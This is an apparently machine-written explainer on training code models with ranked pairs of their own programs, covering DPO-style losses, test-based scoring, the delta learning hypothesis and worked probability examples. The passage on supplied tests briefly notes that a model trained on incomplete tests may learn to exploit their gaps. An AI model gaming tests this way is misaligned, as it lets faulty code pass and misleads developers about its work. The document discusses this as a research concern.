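# Training code models on ranked pairs of their own programs

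## The basic idea: learning from which of two programs is better

Code models are language models that write computer programs. Developers often improve them by training them to imitate good programs, which a person or a more capable model has to write first. With ranked pairs, the model itself writes several programs for the same task. Developers use an outside check to identify which ones run correctly, then train the model to make the working programs more probable relative to the broken ones.

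Suppose a model is asked twice to write a function that checks whether a list of whole numbers contains a duplicate, and it produces these two answers.

```python
# with the sort
def has_duplicate(nums):
    nums.sort()
    for i in range(len(nums) - 1):
        if nums[i] == nums[i + 1]:
            return True
    return False

# without the sort
def has_duplicate(nums):
    for i in range(len(nums) - 1):
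        if nums[i] == nums[i + 1]:
            return True
    return False
```

Both programs compare each number with its right-hand neighbour. That works only if equal numbers sit side by side, which is what the sort is for. A unit test is a small automatic check that runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. On the list 1, 2, 3 both programs correctly return False. On the list 1, 2, 1 the program with the sort returns True, as it should, and the program without the sort returns False. So one passes its tests and the other fails. (With only the list 1, 1, 2 as a test, both would have passed, and nobody would have learned anything.)

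The exercise comes from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) includes a sorting solution much like this one, written by a model trained for that paper. The faulty version is made up.

Training on the pair adjusts the model's parameters so that the program with the sort becomes more probable relative to the program without it. The training signal indicates only which program did better, without explaining the bug. The model learns very little from a single pair, but the hope is that over thousands of pairs, on many tasks, it gets better at writing programs it has never seen.

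### What a program's probability is

A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or a fragment of either. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the task and everything written so far. Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a program and the result is the probability that the model writes exactly that program; Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give the formula in this form. The products soon become tiny, so in practice people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

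log P(program | task) = log P(token 1 | task) + log P(token 2 | task, token 1) + …

If a program consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the program.

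Suppose the model initially gives the program with the sort a log-probability of −14 and the program without it −11. On this scale, a gap of 3 means the model writes the broken program about 20 times as often as the working one. The broken program's shorter length could explain this, because a program's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) divides the sum by the number of tokens, so that length alone counts for less.

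The model assigns a probability to a program's text, regardless of what the program does when it runs. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains an example. Two of its sample programs return the same value for every integer, but one does it in a single line and the other treats zero as a separate case. The trained model's scores for the two, which are scaled changes in log-probability, differ by 0.74. Miao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that training on pairs picks up fine differences in quality among wrong answers. That cannot be right for this example, because the two programs behave identically. Any link between probability and correctness has to come from the tests, which are outside the model.

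### What copying good programs leaves out

Imitation training, which papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the sum above for a program that somebody considers good. It does this by raising the probability of the program's token at each position. Training on the program with the sort might raise its sum from −14 to −12.

The program without the sort doesn't appear in the training objective. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so making the good program more probable must make some other texts less probable, but nothing in the objective specifically lowers the probability of the broken program. The broken program may even become more probable too, because it shares all but one line with the good one, and a change in the parameters that makes the loop more probable after a sort probably also makes it more probable without one.

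Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) observed this in *CodeDPO*. When they trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on correct programs, the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect programs rose. They tested only one small model on one dataset, and a rise for incorrect programs does no harm by itself if correct ones rise faster. But imitation training has no term that ensures they do. Gee and colleagues similarly object that it provides no way to make incorrect or slow code less likely.

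Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) describe a different limitation of next-token training in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, but next-token training treats the one in the training example as the only answer. The duplicate exercise, for instance, can also be solved in one line by comparing the length of the list with the number of distinct values in it. Training a model to imitate the sorting program gives this solution no credit, even though it would pass the same tests.

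Developers can also train a model to imitate its own successes. They sample programs from the model, test them, and train it on the ones that pass. This is called self-imitation or rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in the papers. It does use the tests, and it can reward several different solutions to one task, but it discards the failed programs, so the model can't learn from its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues describe ordinary imitation training as the special case of their ranking method in which each question has only one answer, which leaves nothing to compare.

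A ranking loss is a training objective that depends on how probable the better program is relative to the worse one. In the running example, a good outcome would be −12 for the program with the sort and −15 for the program without it, which changes the odds from twenty to one against the working program to twenty to one in its favour. However, the gap can also widen when both programs become less probable. At −16 and −20 the gap is even wider, but the model has become less likely to write either program.

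*ORPO* (2024), a paper by Hong, Lee and Thorne on text rather than code, adds a ranking term to imitation training and varies the term's weight. At a weight of 0.1, the preferred answers became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them widened.

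### Terms, and the trouble with "reference"

A candidate is one program sampled from a model for a given task. The scorer is anything outside the model being trained that judges candidates. It can be unit tests, a timer, a security scanner, another model or a person. Two candidates for the same task form a pair, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected".

In imitation training, a model usually learns to copy either expert solutions or programs from a stronger model. An expert solution is a program that people wrote or vetted and trust to be good. MBPP includes one with every task, along with a description and a few tests. A stronger model is a more capable model whose programs or judgements help train a weaker one.

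Finally, the frozen copy is the model saved before training and never changed. Comparing the trained model with it shows how much training has changed each program's log-probability. In the good outcome above, subtracting the frozen copy's log-probabilities (−14 and −11) from the trained model's (−12 and −15) gives a change of +2 for the program with the sort and −4 for the program without it. Some ranking losses use these changes instead of the raw log-probabilities.

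The papers use the word "reference" for both the frozen copy and an expert's program. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), the "reference policy" is the frozen copy. The "reference code" of Jain and colleagues is the example solution that comes with a task, and the "reference summaries" in *SLiC-HF*, by Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), are the target texts in a summarisation dataset. In *PLUM*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 writes a "reference solution" that is used only to check GPT-4's own tests. *CodeDPO* uses the word for both a top-ranked program that helps to pick trustworthy tests and the frozen copy in the loss. Usually, a reference *model* or *policy* is the frozen copy, and a reference *solution*, *code* or *summary* is an answer to the task.

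### The loop in four steps

Miao and colleagues ran the procedure in close to its plainest form, so their version is a convenient one to follow.

1. **Sample.** The model writes several candidates for each task, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that they differ. Miao and colleagues collected tasks and tests from the internet, including the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and drew eight candidates per task.
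2. **Score.** A program runs every candidate against the tests for its task. Candidates whose output matched the expected output went into one pile and all the others into a second.
3. **Pair.** A candidate that passed is matched with one that failed the same task. Miao and colleagues picked one such pair per task at random and ended up with roughly 3,000.
4. **Train.** A ranking loss then raises the chosen program relative to the rejected one, across all the pairs.

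The first three steps can finish before the fourth begins, so training doesn't have to involve writing or running programs. This keeps it about as simple as imitation training. After step four, the developers can stop or go back to step one with the improved model.

Scoring is easier than it may seem because the scorer only has to put two candidates in order. Nobody has to decide whether a program that crashes is twice as bad as one that prints a wrong number. But a task produces no pair if all eight candidates fail or all eight pass, so the model can learn from tests of this kind only on tasks it gets right sometimes but not always.

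Papers divide the work into steps differently. Gee and colleagues use three steps, sampling, annotation and optimisation, and pair the programs during the last one. Rafailov and colleagues outlined the same loop for text in 2023, with people in place of the tests: sample two answers to each prompt, ask someone which is better, then train.

### From summaries to programs, 2023–2024

Researchers borrowed ranking losses for code from work on ordinary text. In April 2023, Yuan and colleagues published RRHF, a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that companies were using to fit chatbots to human preferences. They gathered several answers to each question from the model itself, other models and people, and ranked them by human preference or with a model trained to predict it. They then trained the language model to give higher-ranked answers higher probabilities.

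In May 2023, Zhao and colleagues followed with SLiC-HF, which they applied to summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier version of the method ranked a model's sampled summaries by how closely they resembled the target summary in the dataset. SLiC-HF replaced resemblance with human preference, using either pairs that people had already judged or new samples that a trained ranking model put in order.

Later that month, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the frozen copy. They derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human preferences, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. They showed that a model can be trained toward this goal directly with a loss on pairs, without a separate reward model.

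In July 2023, *PanGu-Coder2* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of ranking to code. It ranked programs by whether they failed to compile, crashed, passed some tests or passed all of them. Each pair contained one program from the model in training and one from a "teacher", meaning a stronger model or a human expert. The researchers preferred the teacher's program in a tie and discarded pairs in which it had done worse. The chosen program was therefore always the teacher's, so the model was still learning to imitate the teacher.

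In 2024 several groups sampled both programs in each pair from a model, though they differed considerably in how much outside help they used. In April, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per task from the model and used tests to label them. When none of the five passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen program.

Two papers from June went further and took every program in their pairs from the model being trained. Gee and colleagues ranked the programs by speed as well as correctness. *PLUM* typically sampled 20 candidates per task and did not use the datasets' solutions, but it still relied on a stronger model, GPT-4, for its tests.

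*CodeDPO* appeared in October 2024 with "self generated" code in its title. The phrase is a little misleading because one model, DeepSeekCoder-V2, wrote the programs and the tests, and the researchers used the resulting pairs to train a range of other models. That same month, Miao and colleagues had each model learn from its own eight candidates and argued that it matters which model wrote the programs in the pairs.

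## Deciding whether the method fits: what it needs in place of expert solutions or a stronger model

A developer can improve a code model by collecting expert solutions, copying a stronger model, or having a scorer rank the programs that the model already writes. Ranking doesn't need expert solutions or a stronger model, but among other things, it requires the model to succeed occasionally, which rules it out for some tasks.

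Expert solutions take the most labour, because somebody has to solve every task by hand, and they tend to be few. Gee and colleagues had 384 training tasks from MBPP and decided against training on the supplied solutions because they expected the model to overfit, which means memorising its examples instead of learning something general. However, an expert solution can contain an algorithm that the model would never have written.

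A stronger model can supply solutions faster than experts can, up to the limit of its own ability. But Gee and colleagues point out that legal, financial or privacy constraints often keep developers from relying on one. Money is not always the obstacle, because the price varies widely. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's judgements of the training answers for Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, cost about $10,000. For *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues spent nearly $80 to get about 114,000 pairs from DeepSeek-Coder-V2. A developer whose own model is already the strongest available has no stronger model to use.

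Training on ranked self-generated pairs requires tasks, a scorer, computing time and a model that sometimes gets the task right. Much of the computing time goes into sampling and running programs. Gee and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task, or 38,400 in all. This training also takes somewhat longer than imitation training. Geng and colleagues needed four to six hours on one server to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs, compared with two to four hours for imitation training on 100,000 examples.

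Ranked pairs of a model's own programs can teach it less than expert solutions or a stronger model can. Gee and colleagues assume that the model already knows accurate and efficient solutions and only needs guidance in choosing among them. They say it learns no new information this way, unlike a model trained on a larger model's output. Ranking may raise a model's success rate on a kind of task from one in five to two or three in five, but if the model has never come near a solution, its programs contain nothing for a scorer to pick out.

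### How often the model has to succeed

Suppose the model solves a task with probability p and a developer draws n independent samples. All of them pass with probability pⁿ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With simple pass-or-fail tests, neither result gives a pair, so the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance that 20 samples all fail is 0.99^20, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of a usable pair, which rises to 63% with 100 samples.

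| Success rate on the task | 8 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 57% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 88% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 18% | 63% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model almost always solves is as unproductive as one it almost never solves. If the model passes with a small probability p, about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of at least one pass. That means about 300 samples at a success rate of 1%, and 3,000 at 0.1%.

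The number of pairs a model produces depends on how many tasks it solves on some attempts but not others. Its average success rate is a poor guide to this number. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half averages 50% but produces no pairs.

With 100 samples per task, Gee and colleagues got usable results on 48% of the 384 training tasks from StarCoder-1B, 55% from StarCoder-3B, 65% from CodeLlama-7B and 68% from CodeLlama-13B. Their filter was stricter than the formula above because it required two passing programs and one failing one. At a success rate of 1%, requiring a second pass cuts the chance of keeping a task from 63% to 26%. At 5%, the chance is still 96%, so the models must have lost mostly tasks that they solved very rarely or nearly always. The share of usable tasks rose with model size, which suggests that the smaller models lost tasks mainly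 by failing. A leading model today would probably lose most of MBPP by passing every time.

A developer can find out whether the method fits with a small trial: sampling 20 programs for each of about 100 tasks, running the tests, and counting the tasks with mixed results. If only five tasks have mixed results, the developer needs different tasks or one of the remedies below.

### When no sample passes

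Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a hard task will yield a passing program. In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues usually drew 20 samples per task but drew 50 for Evol-Instruct, whose instructions they found less clear. They still dropped every task without a passing program. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, going from 20 samples to 50 raises the chance of at least one correct program from 18% to about 40%. But passing programs are less trustworthy when correct ones are rare. If the tests wrongly accept one faulty program in a hundred, about half of the programs that pass such a task are faulty.

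Developers can also make the task easier. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from an expert solution and have a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite it as several small functions. They then delete the function bodies and have the model in training fill them in, so it doesn't have to plan the program. If no expert solution exists, developers can start with simpler exercises and return to the hard ones once the model has improved.

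A partial score can separate two programs that both fail, such as one that passes seven tests out of ten and one that passes three. Shen and colleagues already distinguished programs that pass some tests from programs that crash. Nechnech and colleagues score each function separately, so a failing program still gets credit for the functions that work. To check whether these scores reflect the real faults, they replaced the functions that had failed their own tests in failing programs with the expert versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed.

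The evidence that a model can learn from two wrong answers is weaker than it first looks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of maths solutions by a smaller model. When both solutions in each pair were wrong, the score rose from about 71.1% to 71.9%. Pairs with a right answer chosen over a wrong one brought it to 73.0%. Pairs with the wrong answer chosen over the right one also raised the score, by more than the wrong-over-wrong pairs did. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That may be so, but a gain that remains when right and wrong are swapped can't come from which answer was right. For code, this evidence justifies little more than trying wrong-over-wrong pairs where the partial score is good.

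The last resort is a small number of expert solutions. Imitation training on them may raise the success rate enough for sampling to work. Xu and colleagues instead used an expert solution as the chosen program when every sample failed. Nechnech and colleagues added 5,018 rewritten expert solutions to the training data of two Qwen models, where they made up a little under half of the examples. They left these solutions out for a DeepSeek model because programs from outside the model made its results worse. A Qwen model had rewritten the solutions, so their style was probably more familiar to the other two Qwen models.

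### Why a pair can teach when neither program is expert

Imitating a program no better than the model's usual work should leave the model about as good as it was, and imitating a worse one should harm it. A ranked pair also shows how two programs differ. In the duplicate exercise, both programs have the same loop. A ranking loss makes the loop more likely in one program and less likely in the other, so these effects largely cancel, leaving mostly the effect of the sort. The program with the sort reorders the caller's list as a side effect, which a careful programmer would avoid, but it only has to be better than the other program.

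Geng and colleagues developed this idea into the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. They propose that training on pairs can improve a model even when the chosen answers are no better than what it can already produce, and that the model can learn to produce better answers than the chosen ones. Their tests cover general abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, with code as a small part.

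The first controlled experiment used a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, produced 5.9 on average. After it was trained to imitate answers with three headings, it produced fewer. After training with DPO to prefer three headings to two, it produced 81, and in the published example nearly every word is a heading. Pairs with three headings on both sides changed almost nothing (6.1). So the model learned from the preference for three over two to add headings, and it went far beyond anything in its data. The pairs set no upper limit, so the same could happen when the scorer measures something that a program can have too much of.

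The second experiment comes closer to using self-generated pairs. Llama 3.1 8B and a related 3-billion-parameter model answered the same 50,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write.

| What the pairs contrast | Before training | After imitating the chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs | After DPO with the labels reversed |
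|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bold headings over two (headings per answer) | 5.9 | 4.4 | 81.1 | 1.1 |
| The 8B model's own answers over the 3B model's (average of 8 benchmarks) | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Better over worse answers from older, weaker models (average of 8 benchmarks, same 8B model) | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |

The gain of 0.4 points from the model's own answers is small. The comparison with the other columns is more persuasive, since imitation and reversed labels both lowered the average. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks with thorough tests, DPO raised the score from 81.6 to 82.2, while imitation lowered it to 78.0. The last row of the table shows the harm from imitation most clearly, but GPT-4 ranked the answers there, so that result still involved a strong judge.

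In their largest test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 as it was before its training on pairs. The original recipe used answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. Their test instead used two small models, with Qwen 2.5 3B writing every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, and no judge. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored only 45.8.

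These averages hide Qwen 2.5 3B's advantage in code and math. It is about as good as the Tülu model overall, but it scored 87.4 on HumanEval+ against Tülu's 79.8, and twice as high as Tülu on MATH, a set of competition problems. In those subjects, the "weak" data came from the stronger model. Tülu's code results still barely changed. Its HumanEval+ score rose to 81.7, while its score on the original HumanEval fell from 86.2 to 84.4. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is a cleaner case because Llama 3.2 3B and Tülu had nearly equal scores, 75.7 and 76.0. Training on pairs of Llama answers raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

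#### The argument in a simple model

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which sorts points into two classes by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. A vector θ sets the direction of the boundary, and accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the true direction θ*. Two teachers, θ_c and the less accurate θ_r, label every point. Training raises the student's probability for the better teacher's label and lowers its probability for the worse teacher's label.

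Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel exactly, so only their disagreements move the student. Averaged over all points, and with both vectors scaled to length one, the student moves in the direction

θ_c − θ_r.

The better teacher lies closer to θ*, so this difference points partly towards θ*, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The teachers' errors also give it a sideways component, which does damage if it lines up with the student's own errors. That seldom happens in a space with many dimensions, because two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

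The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a single model whose programs are ranked by a test, because the useful difference then comes from the test rather than a second teacher. The theorem shows how two poor examples can together provide useful training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will for code.

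#### How far the result reaches

The largest model Geng and colleagues trained has 8 billion parameters, and nearly all their runs used DPO. Their headline score is the best of five runs with different random seeds, a practice they adopted from the Tülu 3 developers.

The researchers found that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers has to be large enough. With 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The Tülu model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model. During this training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. The researchers suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were better than its own.

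The quality of the chosen answer also matters, up to a point. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this quality fundamentally limits what DPO can achieve. Geng and colleagues saw smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, but little extra benefit once the two models were equally good. This is encouraging for self-generated pairs, because a passing program from the model itself is already at about that level.

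### Model size as a substitute for a scorer

In most of these experiments, nobody checked which answer in a pair was better. The larger model's answer counted as chosen by default. On the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, GPT-4o agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time, but size and quality can part company. Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into unsafe answers, and after training on these pairs the Tülu model's average safety score fell from 93.2 to 85.5. (The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 87.3.)

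Later studies found the rule less reliable than the first results suggested. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known correct answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. Among those from reasoning tasks, the label was correct two times in three. Training a stronger model on one set of such pairs lowered its score.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identify a more systematic problem. If one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one, the model in training can learn to tell the two authors apart by their style. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share a of its answers and the smaller model in a share b. Then a guess based on that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with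 probability

½ + ½ |a − b|.

With shares of 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, regardless of quality. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only the formatting of maths answers could separate chosen from rejected answers perfectly. Pairs from two fixed models also gave poor training results. A 1-billion-parameter model lost 0.1 points on average when trained on them, but gained 4.8 points on average when trained on judge-ranked answers from many models.

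The same formula is a reason to use pairs from a single model. If the model in training writes both programs, a and b can differ only to the extent that style correlates with passing the tests. Some difference will remain, for example if longer programs fail more often, but none of it will come from the programs having different authors. Tests also label each pair individually.

Size-based pairs work in some settings. Lee and colleagues trained on maths solutions from a 7B and a 3B model without checking any answers, and matched the results they got from verified solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Widening the gap between the two models also improved scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming, although the training data was all mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined size-based pairs with GPT-judged ones because each kind improved different abilities. In the *Instella-MoE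 Technical Report* (2026), training on the same kind of data at first made the model less accurate. The developers avoided this by switching off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network. These results support the idea that a model can learn more from a pair than from the better solution alone, but how well this works depends a good deal on the source of the difference between the two solutions.

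### What "no expert" means in practice

Many papers on this method advertise that they do without experts or without powerful models, but they usually still rely on another kind of help. The table covers four works already mentioned and a fifth, *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which set out to use only programs and tests that the model wrote itself.

| Work | Who wrote the programs for training | Who wrote the tests | Outside help that remains |
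|---|---|---|---|
| *Code-Optimise*, Gee and colleagues | The model in training | The makers of MBPP | A dataset of tasks with tests |
| *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues | The model in training | GPT-4 | A stronger model, which also wrote solutions for screening the tests |
| *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | A stronger model for both programs and tests |
| STEP-KTODER, Nechnech and colleagues | The model in training, filling in outlines; for two of three models, also experts | The datasets' makers for whole programs; a strong code model for single functions | An expert solution to every task, and a 32B model to split it up |
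| *DSTC*, Liu and colleagues | StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, for its own training | StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | A worked example in the prompt, from a curated set of ten |

The method in *CodeDPO* differs most from its description. Zhang and colleagues write that it works without "powerful models such as GPT-4", but they trained models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on programs from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a stronger model. The trained models were therefore learning more from a stronger model's successes and failures than from their own.

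STEP-KTODER, by Nechnech and colleagues, is named after KTO, a loss that needs a good or bad label on each program but no pairs. It has the heaviest requirements in the table because it needs expert solutions, both to produce the outline that the model fills in and to check the function tests. It suits a developer who already has a collection of solved problems and wants to make further use of it.

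In *PLUM*, GPT-4 supplies only the tests, so the model in training doesn't learn to imitate its code. But the method still needs a test writer that can solve the tasks reasonably well, because it keeps a test suite only if GPT-4's own solution passes it. Between 42% and 64% of the test suites met this condition, depending on the task collection. This way of getting tests would fail for tasks that the strongest available model can't solve.

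*Code-Optimise* needs no stronger model. It only needs people to supply a description and a few tests for each of several hundred exercises. Writing a test is often easier than writing the program, but not always, because the test's author has to know the right output. Many software projects already have test suites, so this method is the most practical one for a developer who has working code but no licence to train on another company's model.

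In its main experiment, *DSTC* comes closest to working without expert solutions or a stronger model. The task descriptions also came from a StarCoder2 model, which wrote them around existing pieces of code. Liu and colleagues trained a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct, but they don't name the model that wrote its programs and tests, so that run can't show that the method works without outside help. Working without that help also leaves errors in the training data. When they checked the StarCoder2 data with tests from a 236-billion-parameter model, only 51.9% of the chosen programs passed, so nearly half of the programs the model learned to prefer were apparently wrong. Still, only 16.7% of the rejected programs passed, and the trained model improved from 72.0% to 74.4% on HumanEval.

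## Scoring correctness without an expert solution

The hard part of writing a test is getting the expected output right. A short script can produce thousands of lists of whole numbers as inputs, but testing a program that detects duplicates also requires knowing which lists contain one. An expert solution gives the right output for any input. In *Code-A1* (2026), for instance, one model writes tests aimed at the weak points of another model's program, and an expert solution's output replaces any expected output that the test writer got wrong.

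Developers who have no expert solution can get expected outputs from tests that came with the task, from a stronger model, or from the model being trained. They can also do without expected outputs and check whether the candidate programs agree with each other. These methods are listed roughly from most to least trusted, although a less trusted one sometimes produces more useful pairs.

### Tests supplied with the task

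Tests from the people who set a task seldom contain wrong answers, but they often leave cases out. Shi, Yin and colleagues observe in *CodeHacker* that benchmark tests often miss subtle corner cases, so faulty programs pass. *CodeDPO* reports that DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, before training on ranked pairs, solved 47.6% of HumanEval tasks according to the original tests and 39.6% according to the more thorough tests of HumanEval+, which means that about one in six of the programs the original tests accepted was wrong. On MBPP, the same comparison gives nearly one in five. A model trained on such tests may also learn to exploit the gaps.

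Sound tests don't guarantee useful pairs either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the *PLUM* procedure for two models on CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems with its own tests, and the models' average scores stayed at about 72 and 66. The same models gained more than four points each from ordinary coding instructions with tests written by GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of contest problems, whose intricate edge cases they think overwhelm the model. Because both the tasks and the tests changed, the comparison doesn't show that supplied tests are worse. But a developer may well do better with mediocre tests for suitable tasks than with excellent tests for tasks that are too hard.

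### How test errors become wrong pairs

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate programs, of which 300 are correct. The tests accept 210 of the correct programs (70%) and 70 of the 700 wrong ones (10%), so 75% of the accepted programs are correct. The tests reject the remaining 90 correct programs and 630 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the rejected programs are wrong.

If a developer pairs accepted and rejected programs at random, about 66% of the pairs (0.75 × 0.875) have a correct program chosen over a wrong one. About 3% (0.25 × 0.125) are reversed. The remaining 31% contain two correct programs or, more often, two wrong ones.

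So the errors mainly dilute the training signal and only rarely reverse it. If the tests accept a share a of correct programs and a share b of wrong ones, the number of rightly ordered pairs for every reversed pair is

a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)),

which comes to 21 here. The share of correct candidates cancels out of this ratio. It does affect the dilution. With the same tests and only 5% of candidates correct, about 26% of the pairs are rightly ordered, 1% are reversed, and 72% join two wrong programs.

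Tests made without known answers can be much weaker than this. *AdverMCTS* (2026), a method that writes tests to break programs while it searches for a solution, reports that its tests caught 56.7% of the bugs that a simpler search had missed, but also rejected 16.1% of correct programs. Those rates would give only about seven correctly ordered pairs for every reversed one, though bugs that one search has already missed are probably harder to catch than most.

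The arithmetic assumes that the tests' errors are independent from one program to the next, but one bad test affects every candidate for its task. Suppose a test for the duplicate exercise wrongly expects False for the list 1, 2, 1. Every program with the sort fails and every program without it passes, so every pair for this task is reversed. If 3% of all pairs are reversed, a few errors could be scattered through every task, or every pair could be reversed in 3% of the tasks. Drawing more candidates can add enough correct pairs to outweigh scattered errors, but it only adds more reversed pairs for a task with a bad test.

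### Tests written by a stronger model

A stronger model can write the tests, or it can judge the programs by reading them, though such judges sometimes approve faulty functions. *PLUM* has GPT-4 write the tests and, as described earlier, keeps them only if GPT-4's own solution passes them. The prompt gives GPT-4 the role of a teaching assistant. GPT-4 analyses the problem, writes a solution, and then writes assertions, which are one-line checks that stop the program with an error if a result is wrong.

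The filter kept about 64% of the test sets for OSS-Instruct, whose tasks a model wrote around pieces of open-source code, compared with 46% for ShareGPT and 42% for Evol-Instruct. To make up for the losses, the researchers asked GPT-4 for tests three times per task, and six times for Evol-Instruct. If the attempts failed independently, about 95% of the tasks from OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct would have at least one test set that passed the filter, as would about 84% of those from ShareGPT. The true shares are probably lower, because GPT-4 is likely to fail again on a task it has already failed once. On average, three to five tests remained for each task.

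The filter catches disagreements between GPT-4's solution and its tests. If GPT-4 solves the duplicate exercise correctly but gets one expected output wrong, the solution fails that test and the filter drops the set. But if GPT-4 takes "duplicate" to mean two equal neighbours, its solution and tests will share the mistake, and the set will pass the filter. The filter also keeps correct tests that are too easy, and discards good tests when a faulty solution fails them.

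Even so, the surviving tests were good enough to train on. With OSS-Instruct tasks and KTO, all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested improved, by an average of 1.0 to 4.8 points across HumanEval, MBPP and their more thorough versions.

### Tests written by the model itself

A model's own tests tend to be worse than its programs. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter code model. Correct programs passed 69% of the model's tests on MBPP and 84% on a set of LiveCodeBench tasks. But when the researchers planted small faults in the correct programs, a technique called mutation testing, the average test caught only 15% of the faults on MBPP and 6% on LiveCodeBench. Most of the tests were valid, but they would have accepted many wrong programs.

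Training the model on tests it wrote itself, without further precautions, lowered its average coding score. The score fell from 34.7 to 31.1 when the model wrote one fixed set of tests at the start, and to 32.9 when it wrote new tests at each step.

The methods below all start by running every candidate program on every test, which gives a grid of passes and failures. They differ in how they use the grid to choose which programs and tests to trust.

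#### Scoring programs and tests together

In *CodeDPO*, a program earns more credit for passing a trustworthy test, and a test earns more trust when good programs pass it. Each depends on the other, so Zhang and colleagues start every program and every test at a score of 1 and update them in rounds, in the manner of PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages by their links:

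new program score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (sum of the scores of the tests it passes)

new test score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (sum of the scores of the programs that pass it)

The damping factor d sets how much of each program's new score comes from the tests, and how much of each test's new score comes from the programs. In an example with three programs, three tests and d = 0.5, program A passes t1 and t2, program B passes only t1, and program C passes only t3.

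| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (passes t1 and t2) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Program B (passes t1) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Program C (passes t3) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
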